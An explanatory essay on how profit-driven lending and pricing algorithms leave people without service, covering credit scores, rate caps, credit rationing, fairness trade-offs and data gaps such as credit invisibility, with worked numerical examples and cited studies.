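# How profit-driven AI systems leave unprofitable people without service

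## What it means for an algorithm to drop people from service

Banks, delivery companies and AI developers use software to help decide whom they serve, at what price and how well. The software is usually set up to meet a commercial goal such as profit. Some people end up without service because they cost too much to serve, bring in too little money, or leave too little data for the software to assess them. This can happen even if nobody at the company dislikes these people or knows they exist.

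The writer Bryce Covert described one such case, her own, in Capital & Main's *Give Her Credit*. Covert had a well-paid job and paid every bill on time. While she was repaying a student loan, she had a good credit score, the number that American lenders use to estimate whether a person will repay, and she received dozens of credit card offers in the mail. She paid off the loan, took on no new debt, and some years later found that she had no score at all. A broker who ran a check on her for an apartment assumed that something was wrong with her account. The landlord listened to her explanation and rented her the apartment. But when she applied online for a credit card, she was rejected instantly, presumably too fast for any employee to have looked at her finances. Her bank of more than ten years could only tell her to apply for a card and find out.

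### How a credit record becomes a score

Covert's score probably vanished because of how American credit records work. Three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect information on how people repay mortgages, student loans, car loans and credit cards, and sell it to lenders as credit reports. Cooper (2023), in *Consumer Credit Reporting, Credit Bureaus, Credit Scoring, and Related Policy Issues*, a study for the US Congress, explains that lenders supply this information voluntarily and at their own cost. Lenders do not have to report to all three bureaus, so a person's three reports can differ. The reports generally do not include income or assets.

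A formula then turns the report into a number. The most common formulas come from the company FICO, and their scores generally run from 300 to 850, with higher scores meaning lower risk. According to FICO's *Introduction to Credit Scoring*, payment history makes up about 35 percent of the score and the amounts a person owes about 30 percent. The length of the credit history counts for 15 percent, new credit and the mix of credit types count for 10 percent each, and salary is not included.

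The formula produces a score only if the report shows at least one account that has been open for six months and at least one that a lender has reported on within the past six months. NerdWallet's *Credit can die of neglect, but it's preventable* reports that lenders often stop updating an account soon after it closes. A good score can therefore lapse within months, even though the account typically stays on the report for ten years. A lender turned down a 42-year-old millionaire for a car loan because he had no score, according to NerdWallet. He rented his home, and his only credit card belonged to his business.

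Other people never had a credit record. José Quiñónez, whose story appears in Marketplace's *We all have a credit score. Or do we?* (2022), grew up in an immigrant family that earned cash, paid its bills in cash and had no bank account. A person with no record at a nationwide bureau is *credit invisible*. A person whose record is too thin or too old for a score has an *unscored record*. The notice for such customers in Capital One's *Your Credit Score and the Price You Pay for Credit* states that the bureaus "may not have enough information about your credit history to calculate a score," but does not assess whether the customers would repay.

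### From a prediction to a decision

A credit score is a prediction, which a lender can then use to decide whom to refuse. FICO's main scores predict the chance that a person will fall at least 90 days behind on any debt in the following 24 months, according to CardRates, a commercial site about credit cards. An algorithm's *objective* is the quantity its designers build it to maximize or minimize, and the designers of a model like this want to minimize its errors. The lender that buys the score has a different objective, usually profit, and pursues it by setting a *threshold*, the cut-off score that separates the people who get an offer from the people who do not.

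Where a profit-seeking lender puts the threshold depends on the *margin*, which is what a customer brings in minus what it costs to serve that customer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a loan earns the lender $100 if the borrower repays and loses $900 if the borrower defaults, and that handling it costs $20 either way. If the probability of default is *p*, the expected margin in dollars is

100(1 − *p*) − 900*p* − 20 = 80 − 1,000*p*

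which is positive only when *p* is below 8 percent. A borrower with a 7 percent risk earns the lender $10 on average, and a borrower with a 9 percent risk costs it $10. So the borrower at 9 percent gets no loan, although 91 out of 100 people with that risk would repay. Someone at the lender chose profit as the objective, and the cut-off follows from that choice and the lender's costs. No one had to form a view of the borrower.

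Thresholds differ between lenders and change over time. FICO gives the example of one lender that keeps its lowest interest rates for scores above 730 and another that keeps them for scores above 760. Chase's *Can you buy a house with no credit?* puts the usual minimum for a conventional mortgage at about 620. According to BankSouth Mortgage's *Low or No Credit Score?*, Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that sets the rules for many American home loans, used to require a minimum score for certain loans, usually 620, but has since changed that rule. A rule change like this can bring people into the market even if their finances stay the same.

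*Coverage* is the share of a whole population, not only of applicants or users, that a service reaches at usable quality. A lender's approval rate doesn't measure coverage because it counts only people who apply. If 100 of a town's 1,000 adults apply for a loan and 90 get one, the approval rate is 90 percent and coverage is 9 percent. If the lender had discouraged the ten people it rejected from applying, its approval rate would have been 100 percent, but coverage would still be 9 percent.

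Profit and coverage often rise together, because a company that finds a cheaper way to serve people, or a better way to assess them, can profit from customers it used to leave out. But serving a customer who costs more to serve than they bring in raises coverage and lowers profit, so an algorithm whose only objective is profit will leave that customer out.

### Exclusion, bias and other reasons for going without

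*Exclusion* means having no usable offer. It can result from a refusal, an unaffordable price, quality too poor to be useful, missing data, or a company that never gets in touch. In *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* (2025), the economist Catherine Tucker uses "algorithmic exclusion" more narrowly, for failure or harm that arises because a system has too little data about a person.

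Bias is a different fault, in which the system has the data but gets the decision wrong, often in a way that harms one group more than others. In 2014, for example, a few months after stepping down as chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, Ben Bernanke tried without success to refinance his mortgage, though he was earning at least $250,000 a speech. Aspen Public Radio (2014), citing the *New York Times*, reported the likely explanation that automated mortgage rules count a recent change of job against the borrower. A better rule would have fixed Bernanke's problem, but a better rule for reading credit histories would not have helped Covert, because her bank had no history to read.

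A person can be both misjudged and excluded, as Bernanke was when a wrong judgment left him with no offer. But a model can also exclude people without making an error. The borrower with the 9 percent risk in the example above gets no loan even if the model estimates that risk perfectly. A lender could therefore remove every bias from its predictions and still leave many people without loans.

People also go without a service for reasons that have little to do with profit. One way to distinguish these cases is to ask what would happen if serving a person became profitable. A company that had excluded the person because they were unprofitable would now make an offer. A company that was prejudiced against the person or legally barred from serving them still would not, and a person who did not want the service would decline it.

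Prejudice is the hardest of these for an outsider to distinguish. In 2016 Amazon offered free same-day delivery in the ZIP codes on all sides of Roxbury, a mostly Black part of Boston, but not in Roxbury itself. Boston magazine's *Amazon Offers Same-Day Delivery Everywhere in Boston—Except Roxbury* quotes JD Nelson, a resident who had belonged to Amazon's paid Prime program for three years and could have walked to the served area in 15 minutes. An Amazon vice president said that demographics played no role and, according to NPR (2016), that the company based its coverage on where Prime customers lived. Bloomberg, which first reported the gap, found no evidence that Amazon had used race. Less than a week later, according to GeekWire, Amazon said it would add Roxbury.

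A prejudiced company could have drawn the same map, so the map alone is not enough to establish the motive. In law, a neutral rule has a *disparate impact* when it burdens a legally protected group more than others, whatever the intent behind it. NCLC, a consumer law center, reports that since July 21, 2026, the federal rule on credit discrimination has included the position that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover such effects.

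Low demand is easier to recognize but does not always last. FICO uses the term "credit retired" for some people with clean histories who no longer borrow, often because they have paid off their homes. No one is excluding them as long as they don't want a loan. Covert, who disliked debt, was in much the same position until she decided she needed a card and her lack of a record began to exclude her.

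Legal and security limits can also prevent a company from serving a customer when both are willing. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, says in its *Comment for 1002.2* that a lender may consider laws restricting dealings with citizens of a particular country, and that a blocked card payment does not count as a credit refusal when the circumstances suggest fraud. These limits can still be hard to separate from profit. If the law permits a customer but the required checks cost more than the customer brings in, a company that refuses service is protecting its margin.

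### Five routes that leave no refusal to count

Profit-driven AI systems exclude people in five main ways. Each is silent, meaning it can leave people without service without refusing them, or with a refusal that is easy to miss.

- There may be no profitable price, because serving a person costs more than the company could ever earn from them. The company then does not sell a product that would suit them, and they find nothing to apply for.
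- There may be no data, so that the software cannot produce a prediction. Some of these people apply and get a refusal, as Covert did, but a plain count of refusals mixes them with bad risks, and those who expect a rejection stay away.
- A company may judge people by their area, a practice that in lending goes by the name *redlining*. Where a service simply stops at a boundary, the people beyond it cannot place an order for anyone to reject.
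- People may get no invitation, because marketing software sends offers only to those it expects to be profitable. Those who never hear of an offer do not ask for it.
- People may leave after poor service, when a product works badly for them. The company's records then show customers who went of their own accord.

In American credit law, much depends on whether someone applies. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to tell applicants their decisions and to keep records of applications (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). The legal term for a refusal is "adverse action", which the eCFR, the online edition of federal rules, defines by reference to the amount or terms that someone requested in an application.

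The CFPB's commentary describes a phone call in which a man states his income and asks whether he qualifies for a loan for vacant land. The employee explains the lender's general policies and offers to send a form. Legally, the man has only made an inquiry, so if he never returns the form, there is no refusal to find.

Loss of service is easier to trace when it affects existing customers than when people were never served. If a lender closes accounts with low credit limits, for example under $400, and keeps the larger ones open, the CFPB treats each closure as adverse action and the lender must notify the customers. A lender that never offers small accounts has nobody to notify. Similarly, a card issuer that drops a customer for moving out of its service area has generally taken adverse action, unless the contract provided for it, but someone who has always lived outside the area does not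 appear in the issuer's files.

### Why lending has the longest record

Even with these gaps, lending has a longer measured record of who gets served than any other service. Cooper recounts that American lenders began to automate their decisions in the 1970s, first with credit scores and later with new kinds of data. In 1975 Congress passed the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, which requires many lenders to report and publish information on individual mortgages. CFPB's *Mortgage data (HMDA)* describes this information as the most comprehensive public source on the US mortgage market. It is meant partly to show whether lenders are meeting the housing needs of their communities. In 1977 Congress passed the Community Reinvestment Act (CRA), under which regulators grade banks on how well they meet the credit needs of their whole communities.

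The mortgage data cover the applications that lenders receive and the loans they make or buy, according to Chase's *Home Mortgage Disclosure Act Overview*, so families that never applied are missing. Researchers have to find these families in other ways, such as through surveys or by comparing lending records with a count of everyone who lives in a place.

*General-purpose AI* has no comparable record. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) uses the term for AI models and systems "that can perform a wide variety of tasks". The term covers chat assistants and the models that companies build into other products, including products for lending, hiring or customer service. People usually don't apply to use a chat assistant as they would for a loan, so there is usually no approval rate. Someone who cannot afford the subscription, or who gives up after getting poor answers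 in their own language, has not been refused and will not appear in a count of the assistant's active users.

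## When no price makes a customer profitable

The lender in the earlier example charged every borrower $100 and turned away the one with a 9 percent risk of default. It could have charged that borrower $120 instead, for an expected margin of 120 × 0.91 − 900 × 0.09 − 20, or $8.20. But this assumes the risk stays at 9 percent when the price rises. If the higher price pushes the risk above about 9.8 percent, the expected margin is negative again.

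*Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1981) gives two reasons why a higher interest rate can increase a lender's risk. The first is *adverse selection*. A lender cannot see exactly how risky each applicant is, and when the rate rises, borrowers who expect to repay in full drop out first, while those who doubt they will repay have less reason to care about the rate. The second is that a higher rate changes what borrowers do with the money. The borrowers in the paper are firms choosing among investment projects, and a high rate encourages them to choose projects that fail more often but pay more when they succeed.

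A lender that raises its interest rate collects more from each borrower who repays, but fewer borrowers repay. Above some rate, the losses can outweigh the extra interest, and the lender's expected return starts to fall. The lender will not lend above that rate, even to someone who offers to pay more. It may lend to some applicants and refuse others who look exactly the same.

A bank can exclude a whole group of borrowers for the same reason. Suppose it can tell several groups apart, and the highest return it can earn differs by group. If that return is below what the bank pays for its funds, the bank would lose money on the group at every interest rate, so it makes the group no loans. Stiglitz and Weiss called such groups "redlined", although their model doesn't involve neighborhoods. If funds became cheap enough, the bank would start lending to the group. They also pointed out that an excluded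 group's projects could be worth more in total than the projects that get loans. The bank may still refuse to fund them because it considers only its own return, not the borrower's gain.

### Why a small loan can fail at every rate

The size of a loan matters too, because much of the work of making one costs about the same whether it is large or small. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lender pays 5 percent a year for its funds and spends $60 to process each one-year loan. Borrowers who default repay nothing. At interest rate *r*, written as a decimal, the share who default is 0.04 + 0.4*r*, so each dollar lent brings back on average

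(1 + *r*)(0.96 − 0.4*r*) = 0.96 + 0.56*r* − 0.4*r*²

dollars. To break even, each dollar has to bring back $1.05 to pay for the funds, plus its share of the $60. On a $10,000 loan that share is 0.6 cents, so the loan must return 1.056 per dollar. On a $500 loan the share is 12 cents, and the loan must return 1.17.

| Interest rate | Share who default | Return per dollar lent | Margin on a $10,000 loan | Margin on a $500 loan |
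| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 12% | 1.056 | $0 | −$57 |
| 36% | 18.4% | 1.110 | $538 | −$30 |
| 70% | 32% | 1.156 | $1,000 | −$7 |
| 100% | 44% | 1.120 | $640 | −$25 |

The $10,000 loan breaks even at an interest rate of 20 percent. The $500 loan loses money at every rate, so a lender with these costs does not offer it. Its return peaks at 1.156, when the rate is 70 percent, and it needs 1.17 to break even. The smallest loan that can break even is about $566. The default rates are the same for both loans, so the person who wants $500 is no riskier than the person who wants $10,000.

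A bank's return may not peak below the highest rate that borrowers will pay. *On the Possibility of Credit Rationing in the Stiglitz-Weiss Model* (Arnold, 2005) re-examines the best-known version of the model, in which borrowers differ only in a risk that the bank cannot see. It proves that the return in this version can dip as the rate rises, but is always greatest at the highest rate that anyone will pay. While some borrowers still expect a profit, the bank is not getting the whole return on their projects, and it can get more by raising the rate until even the riskiest borrowers are barely willing to borrow. A group then goes without loans only if its projects earn less than the funds cost, and a bank with perfect information would refuse it too.

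Arnold's proof does not apply to the $500 loan, because it covers banks that have no processing costs and the example above assumes a link between the interest rate and defaults. In that example, the lender excludes borrowers only if there is both a $60 processing cost and a peak. It would make the loan without the cost, since 1.156 is well above 1.05, and without the peak it could keep raising the rate until the interest covered the $60.

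### How a rate cap moves the line

A legal cap on interest rates can stop a lender before it reaches the peak. With a 36 percent cap in the example, each dollar lent can return at most about $1.110. The smallest loan that breaks even rises from $566 to about $1,000, so someone who needs $700 no longer gets an offer.

But a cap can also help borrowers. A lender with no competitors could charge 70 percent for the $10,000 loan and make $1,000. Under the cap it would still lend, because it would make $538, and the default rate would fall from 32 percent to 18.4 percent. Stiglitz and Weiss describe a similar case, in which a cap raises a country's total output by keeping borrowers on safer projects. The effect of a cap therefore depends on how much of the interest covers the lender's costs and how much is profit it could give up and still lend.

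In March 2021, Illinois's Predatory Loan Prevention Act capped most consumer loans at 36 percent a year, including fees. The law exempts banks and credit unions. Bolen, Elliehausen and Miller (2023), in *Credit for me but not for thee*, studied its effect on installment loans without collateral. They cite an estimate that a lender charging 36 percent breaks even only on loans of about $2,900 or more. Before the cap, subprime borrowers in Illinois (those with credit scores below 600) got 90 percent of these loans from finance companies, which lent them less than $2,000 on average.

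Bolen and colleagues used credit bureau data to compare how lending changed in Illinois and in neighboring Missouri, which had no cap, between the six months before the cap and the six months after it. Lending grew in both states, but more slowly in Illinois. Measured against the Missouri trend, subprime borrowers in Illinois got 38 percent fewer loans, and their average loan was 35 percent larger, as one would expect when lenders have fixed costs. The total amount they borrowed fell by 14 percent. Loans to people with scores of 650 or more rose by 16 percent, but this increase was not statistically significant in the county-level analysis. Banks and credit unions were free to fill the gap, but together they made only 571 more subprime loans than before the cap, while other lenders made 20,797 fewer.

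Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, objected in Credit Slips' *Impact of the Illinois Predatory Loan Prevention Act* (2023) that the study counts loans, not borrowers. If someone replaces two $1,000 loans with one for $2,000, the number of loans falls but nobody loses access. The data also leave out most payday loans, because most payday lenders don't report to credit bureaus. Levitin was responding to an earlier draft, whose figures implied that subprime borrowers were borrowing only 4 percent less money. The later figure of 14 percent is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show how many people lost access.

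The Center for Responsible Lending, in *Payday Lending Supporters Promote Flawed Analysis to Justify Predatory Interest Rates* (2023), added that Covid may have affected the two states differently. Bolen and colleagues had only two quarters of data from before the cap, so they could do little to check whether the states had been following similar trends. The center also argued that the law was meant to reduce high-cost lending, so a drop in such lending does not by itself prove harm.

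The study's evidence of harm is much weaker than its evidence on lending. It comes from a survey that the Online Lenders Alliance, a trade group, emailed to about 38,860 customers of four lenders that had stopped operating in Illinois. Only 699 people, fewer than 2 percent, responded. They described paying bills late, cutting back on everyday expenses and losing their utilities. With so few responses and no comparison group, the survey cannot establish that the cap caused these problems.

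The law's defenders also have weak figures. *The PLPA is Still Working* (Adams, Cowan and Miller, 2026) reports that the lending recorded in a state database grew from about $1.0 billion in 2019 to more than $1.4 billion in both 2023 and 2024. The paper, whose co-author Adams helped draft the law, acknowledges that the database now covers different kinds of loans, so the totals don't show whether the same people can still borrow.

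They also estimate that the cap saves Illinois consumers $663.9 million a year, which is the average amount borrowers paid annually in interest and fees on high-cost loans from 2015 to 2019. The estimate doesn't subtract the interest people now pay on other loans or the value of loans they can no longer get. Some lenders also still charge more than 36 percent by working through banks in states without caps. Adams and colleagues describe an Illinois woman who got a loan at 159.51 percent in November 2023 from a Chicago company with a partner bank in Utah.

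*Less for You, More for Me* (Chakrabarti, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, partly answers Levitin's objection by tracking households instead of counting loans. It uses credit records for nearly four million households to compare Illinois, North Dakota and South Dakota, which introduced 36 percent caps, with seven states that had none. Among the tenth of borrowers with the lowest credit scores, debt fell by 14.7 percent and the number of accounts by 19.6 percent, relative to other borrowers. The share who were behind on their payments did not change. People with somewhat better scores got more credit, which suggests that lenders moved their money toward safer customers.

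The results for Illinois alone are less clear. Debt among the riskiest borrowers still fell there, but the number of accounts did not change significantly, and Chakrabarti and colleagues found no clear shift toward safer customers. The caps seem to have reduced borrowing by the riskiest people, but it is unknown how many of them in Illinois lost access altogether.

A similar argument is now under way over credit cards, where the interest rates at issue are much lower. Sweet (2026) reported on November 21, in *Trump vows to work with Democrats to cap credit card interest rates*, that President Donald Trump had promised to work on a cap with the incoming Democratic Congress. The standard proposal is a 10 percent cap, and the median card rate in August was about 22.2 percent. Trump had proposed a cap in January, but banks fought it and the Republican Congress did little to pass it. Elizabeth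 Warren, the Democrat likely to chair the Senate Banking Committee, wants a cap, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley has proposed several.

Card companies say that a cap would force them to cancel the cards of poorer and riskier customers. Researchers who studied Trump's original campaign pledge estimated that Americans would save about $100 billion a year in interest, and that the industry would stay profitable but might cut its rewards. Both could be right, because a card company can stay profitable by dropping the customers it would lose money on. In the loan example, a 10 percent cap limits the return to 1.012 per dollar. That is less than the 1.05 needed to pay for the funds, so the lender would refuse that group a loan of any size. It is much harder to say how many people would lose their cards, because the Illinois cap was more than three times as high and applied to a different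 kind of credit.

### Making the cheap version worse

A company can also exclude people by offering them a service too poor to be useful, and it may do so even when a better version would pay for itself. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) explains why. It considers a seller with no competitors that knows some buyers value quality more than others but cannot tell which buyers are which. The seller therefore offers several versions and lets people choose. Buyers who would pay for the best version may settle for a cheaper one, which gives the seller a reason to make the cheaper versions worse.

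Suppose a budget buyer values each unit of quality at $6 and a keen buyer values it at $8. A version with *q* units costs the seller *q*²/2 dollars to provide. The premium version has 8 units, costs $32 and is worth $64 to the keen buyer. A basic version with 6 units costs $18, and the seller can charge the budget buyer $36 for it. But the keen buyer values the basic version at $48 and would gain $12 by buying it. To keep the keen buyer on the premium version, the seller must leave them the same $12 gain, so it can charge only $52 for that version.

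Now suppose the seller cuts the basic version to 4 units. This version costs $8 to provide and sells for $24, so the margin on the budget buyer falls from $18 to $16. But the keen buyer would now gain only $8 from the basic version, so the seller can raise the premium price by $4, to $56. The seller's total profit from the two buyers rises by $2.

If there are three keen buyers for every budget buyer, the seller does best by dropping the basic version. It loses the $16 margin on the budget buyer, but it can then charge the full $64 for the premium version and earn $8 more from each of the three keen buyers. The budget buyer goes without service despite being willing to pay more than it costs to provide. Competition limits this, since a rival could win the budget buyer with a better basic version. But where a company has some power over its prices, the incentive applies to any tiered service,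 including AI assistants with a free tier.

### What fairness rules cost a lender

A lender that charges everyone the same price can still choose whom to approve, and the law or its own policy may require it to treat groups alike. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro calculated how much profit a lender would lose by meeting such a requirement. They used about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003, and data on who later defaulted, for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers. They assumed that a loan breaks even when the borrower has an 82 percent chance of not defaulting, and worked out the most profitable cut-off scores under different rules.

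| Rule | What the lender must do | Share of maximum profit kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fairness rule | Set the most profitable cut-off for each group | 100% |
| Race blind | Use one cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Approve the same share of each group's non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Approve the same share of each group's non-defaulters, and the same share of its defaulters | 80.2% |
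| Demographic parity | Approve the same share of every group | 69.8% |

Ignoring race costs this lender almost nothing, while approving every group at the same rate costs it about 30 percent of its profit. A lender whose only objective is profit would not choose the stricter rules. Hardt, Price and Srebro favored equal opportunity partly because the lender loses money under it when its scores are bad at identifying the reliable borrowers in a group, which gives it a reason to improve the scores.

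The exact costs depend on the borrowers and the loan terms. Bansal (2025), in *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending*, tested similar rules on simulated borrowers. Losses were smaller under equal opportunity than under demographic parity when the rules applied to race ($365,000 versus $450,000), but slightly larger when they applied to gender ($404,000 versus $398,000). All of Bansal's lending models lost money at the standard settings, including the one with no fairness rule, so these figures are a poor guide to how much profit a real lender would give up.

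Fairness rules of this kind also do little to expand coverage. They compare groups, so a lender can obey them while approving very few people in any group. They don't make a $500 loan earn enough to cover its processing costs.

### How the search for profit brings people in

The profit motive also gives lenders a reason to find ways of serving people they now refuse. In the loan example, the lender could offer the $500 loan if it cut its processing cost below $53. With a $20 cost, it would break even by charging about 29 percent, which is below the Illinois cap. Even with the $60 cost, it could lend $500 at about 43 percent if it had enough information to pick out borrowers whose default rate starts at 1 percent instead of 4 percent.

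In *Regulating Credit*, Cherry (2024) found signs of this among American nonbank lenders that make personal loans. Cherry measured how closely each lender's interest rates followed credit bureau data. Lenders that relied less on this data charged lower rates than other lenders did to borrowers with the same credit records, and fewer of their customers fell behind on payments. These lenders probably knew something about their customers that the credit records left out.

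In 2015 and 2016, court rulings and lawsuits led four states (New York, Vermont, Connecticut and Colorado) to start enforcing rate caps on these lenders. Nonbank credit fell by 10 percent. About a fifth of the lenders left, nearly all of them better-informed ones. Average rates fell, mainly because the riskiest borrowers no longer got loans, but rates rose by 1.1 percentage points for borrowers who looked the same on paper. The share of adults with a credit score also fell, which suggests that the departed lenders had been helping people build a credit record.

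The states brought in licensing and inspections at the same time, which raised lenders' fixed costs, but in Cherry's model the caps account for most of the lost credit. In a simulation, raising the cap from 21 to 28 percent and cutting the fixed costs of regulation by 45 percent increased subprime borrowers' access to credit by 7.8 percent. So a moderately higher cap can keep more lenders in the market while still holding down some prices.

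Better information does not help everyone, however. Cherry also simulated a ban on advanced screening tools such as machine learning. High-risk borrowers gained from the ban, because lenders had to charge them the same rates as safer people with the same credit score. The safer borrowers paid more and got fewer loans. Access fell most for minority borrowers, whose credit scores predict repayment less accurately. Pricing by risk thus brings in people who are safer than their scores indicate, but raises the price for those who are riskier.

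Profit can also work against prejudice. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1957 that some people have a "taste for discrimination" and will give up money to satisfy it. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin 2022) models this taste as an extra amount that a prejudiced decision-maker demands before accepting someone from a disliked group. In the example from the previous section, a borrower with a 7 percent risk earned the lender $10 on average. A prejudiced lender that demands at least $15 from members of that borrower's group would refuse the loan, and an unprejudiced rival could make it and earn the $10. Profit-based tests for discrimination rely on the same reasoning and compare how profitable loans to different groups turned out to be.

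But an unprejudiced firm can sometimes earn more by copying other people's prejudice. In Jin's model, a firm hires workers using records left by a prejudiced interviewer. One algorithm learns from the people the interviewer accepted and predicts who is qualified. The other predicts whom the interviewer would have accepted. If the prejudice was strong, the few people who got through were exceptional in ways the interviewer noticed but never wrote down. The first algorithm then overrates new applicants whose records look similar. Jin proved that above a certain level of past prejudice, the firm earns more on average by using the algorithm that copies the interviewer. The model has only one firm, though. In a real market, a competitor with better records could still profit from hiring the people the copying algorithm rejects.

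## When there is too little data to score someone

Every calculation so far has started from an estimate of the borrower's risk, but lenders have no estimate for people whose credit report is missing, or too thin or old for FICO's formula. Lenders need a separate rule for these applicants. The Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025) reports that most creditors lend only to people with a sufficient credit history and a score. These creditors generally reject people for having no score, even though the scoring company hasn't rated them as bad risks. Such a rule would explain why Covert's online application failed instantly.

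Such a rule can be profitable even when many of the people it turns away would repay. The loan from the first example earns 80 − 1,000*p* dollars on average. Suppose that unscored applicants have an average default risk of 10 percent. Lending to all of them would lose $20 per loan, so the lender refuses them all. If half of them have a risk of 4 percent and half a risk of 16 percent, the lender would earn $40 on each of the safer applicants if it could identify them, or $20 per applicant checked. The lender will therefore run a check that costs $15 and lend to the safer half, but if the check costs $25, it will refuse everyone.

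Checking an applicant's finances directly can cost too much for a small loan. The Federal Reserve notes that lenders have long read applicants' bank statements for mortgages and business loans. Until recently, the industry considered this too expensive for consumer loans of $1,000 or less because it took a lot of staff time. A $500 loan repaid in three installments brings in $30.30 at 36 percent interest and $20.13 at 24 percent, before losses and costs.

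### Missing facts and wrong weights

Tucker (2023), in *Algorithmic exclusion*, explains how this differs from bias with a standard equation of social science:

*Y* = *Xβ* + *ε*

Here *Y* is what the model should predict, such as the chance that someone repays. *X* is a list of facts about that person, *β* is the set of weights that the model has learned from other people, and *ε* is the error. Most researchers who study algorithmic bias look for faults in *β*. For example, a hiring model might put too much weight on a four-year degree, because people who went to community college had fewer opportunities. Algorithmic exclusion occurs when *X* is missing, so there are no facts to apply the weights to, even if the weights are perfect. Tucker compares it to a car's navigation system in a tunnel, where the map may be flawless but the system can't locate the car.

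Poorer people are more likely to have gaps in *X*, partly because they leave fewer digital traces. Tucker's 2023 paper gives the example of Street Bump, an app that used the sensors in drivers' phones to find potholes in Boston. It needed a smartphone and plenty of mobile data, so it collected less information in poorer neighborhoods, which could have left their roads unrepaired. The city eventually had its own employees collect the data.

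Other people have enough records, but no one can link them. To combine databases, a company needs a *key*, such as a name, address or phone number, to establish that two records belong to the same person. Poor families move more often and sometimes live in places without a stable address. Phone companies reassign almost 35 million numbers a year, so a number can also connect a person to a stranger's records.

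*Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and three colleagues, 2024) tested whether better-off people have fuller records with data brokers, companies that collect personal information from many sources and sell it. It reports five field tests covering 15 brokers. People with higher incomes or homes in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile, and their profiles were more likely to be accurate. Differences between the brokers, including their methods, explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. Time spent online and the number of devices a person owned seemed to matter more.

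The brokers' coverage was also thin in general. In an earlier test described in Tucker's 2023 paper, researchers recruited 35,000 people and asked brokers to predict their age and gender from browser cookies. Eight of the 14 brokers that predicted gender did so for fewer than 600 cookies. In an earlier talk, also called *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, Neumann and Tucker reported that the accuracy of the gender predictions ranged from 25.7 to 62.7 percent across brokers, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing.

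Three of the same researchers ran a more detailed test on Experian, which is a data broker as well as a credit bureau. For *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński (2022) took 35,720 registered voters in North Carolina, with equal numbers of Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. They sent Experian the voters' names and addresses, bought its estimates of their ages, and compared these with the ages in the voter file. Experian found no match for 27 percent of the Hispanic voters and 18 percent of the white voters. It both found a match and got the age right for 51 percent of Hispanic voters and 64 percent of white voters. This figure was 45 percent for Hispanic voters in the poorest ZIP codes and 67 percent for white voters in the richest.

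These tests support Tucker's claim that poorer people leave less usable data, but they don't show that anyone was denied a loan. The brokers were selling marketing data, and Kaplan and colleagues point out that the Experian service they tested is not one lenders use for credit decisions.

### Why filling in the blanks often fails

Statisticians have standard ways of filling in missing values, known as *imputation*, such as inserting the average or copying the value from people who are similar in other ways. A lender that knows someone's rent, job and savings can make a reasonable guess at their income. Tucker argues that many excluded people have "no row in the dataset", so the software has no facts it could use to find people who resemble them. Tucker also says that companies often return no prediction instead of attempting imputation.

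Inserting the average would not help the applicants in the example above either. The lender would assign each of them a 10 percent risk, which is over its 8 percent limit, and refuse them all as before. The software would make a prediction for everyone, but it still could not identify the safer half.

Two US Senate bills, the Eliminating Bias in Algorithmic Systems Act of 2023 and the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025, don't mention exclusion. Tucker proposed in 2025 that lawmakers add it to the harms that such laws cover. Companies would then have to look for people their systems cannot assess, which requires different audits from those that check predictions for bias. Credit bureaus could also tell people which missing facts, such as a record of rent payments, might have changed a decision.

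The proposal deliberately doesn't specify what a company should do once it finds that it is excluding people. A company could therefore respond by issuing poor predictions for everyone. Tucker replies that auditors can at least examine a poor prediction and find out what went wrong. That may help regulators, but an applicant who gets an inaccurate low score instead of no score still doesn't get the loan.

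### How many Americans have no score

In 2015 the CFPB estimated that 25.9 million American adults, or 11.0 percent, had been credit invisible in December 2010. Policymakers and lenders cited that figure for a decade. In June 2025 the bureau's *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025) lowered the 2010 estimate to 13.5 million, or 5.8 percent, and put the December 2020 figure at 7.0 million, or 2.7 percent.

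No one can count credit invisible people directly, because they are missing from the files that a researcher would count. The CFPB uses subtraction instead:

credit invisible adults = all adults − adults with a credit record

The CFPB gets the number of adults from the Census Bureau. To estimate how many have a credit record, it now counts those in an anonymous 2 percent sample of one credit bureau's files and multiplies by 50. In 2020 there were about 258 million adults, and an estimated 251 million of them had a record, which leaves about 7 million without one.

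Before making its estimate, the CFPB removes records of people who have died or who live outside the 50 states and Washington, D.C., and records with no birth year. It also tries to remove fragments, which are pieces of a person's history that the credit bureau has not matched to that person's main file. Counting a fragment would count the same person twice. The CFPB assumes that a record is a fragment if it disappears within four years, so its estimate for 2020 required data from December 2024.

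Subtracting one large number from another to get a small one makes the result very sensitive to errors. An error of 1 percent in the count of people with records, or 2.5 million people, would change the 2020 estimate by more than a third. The original estimate had a larger error of this kind because the CFPB's old sample left out every record that contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so the subtraction counted people with those records as having none.

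A smaller mistake had the opposite effect. The 2015 report counted a file as a credit record even if it held only inquiries, which appear when a lender checks someone's credit and show no history of borrowing. Reclassifying people with only inquiries on file raised the invisible share for 2010 from 11.0 to 12.0 percent, and adding the missing records then lowered it to 5.8 percent.

| Share of US adults | 2010, original | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
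| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scored record | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Unscored record, too old | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| Unscored record, too thin | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| No record (credit invisible) | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

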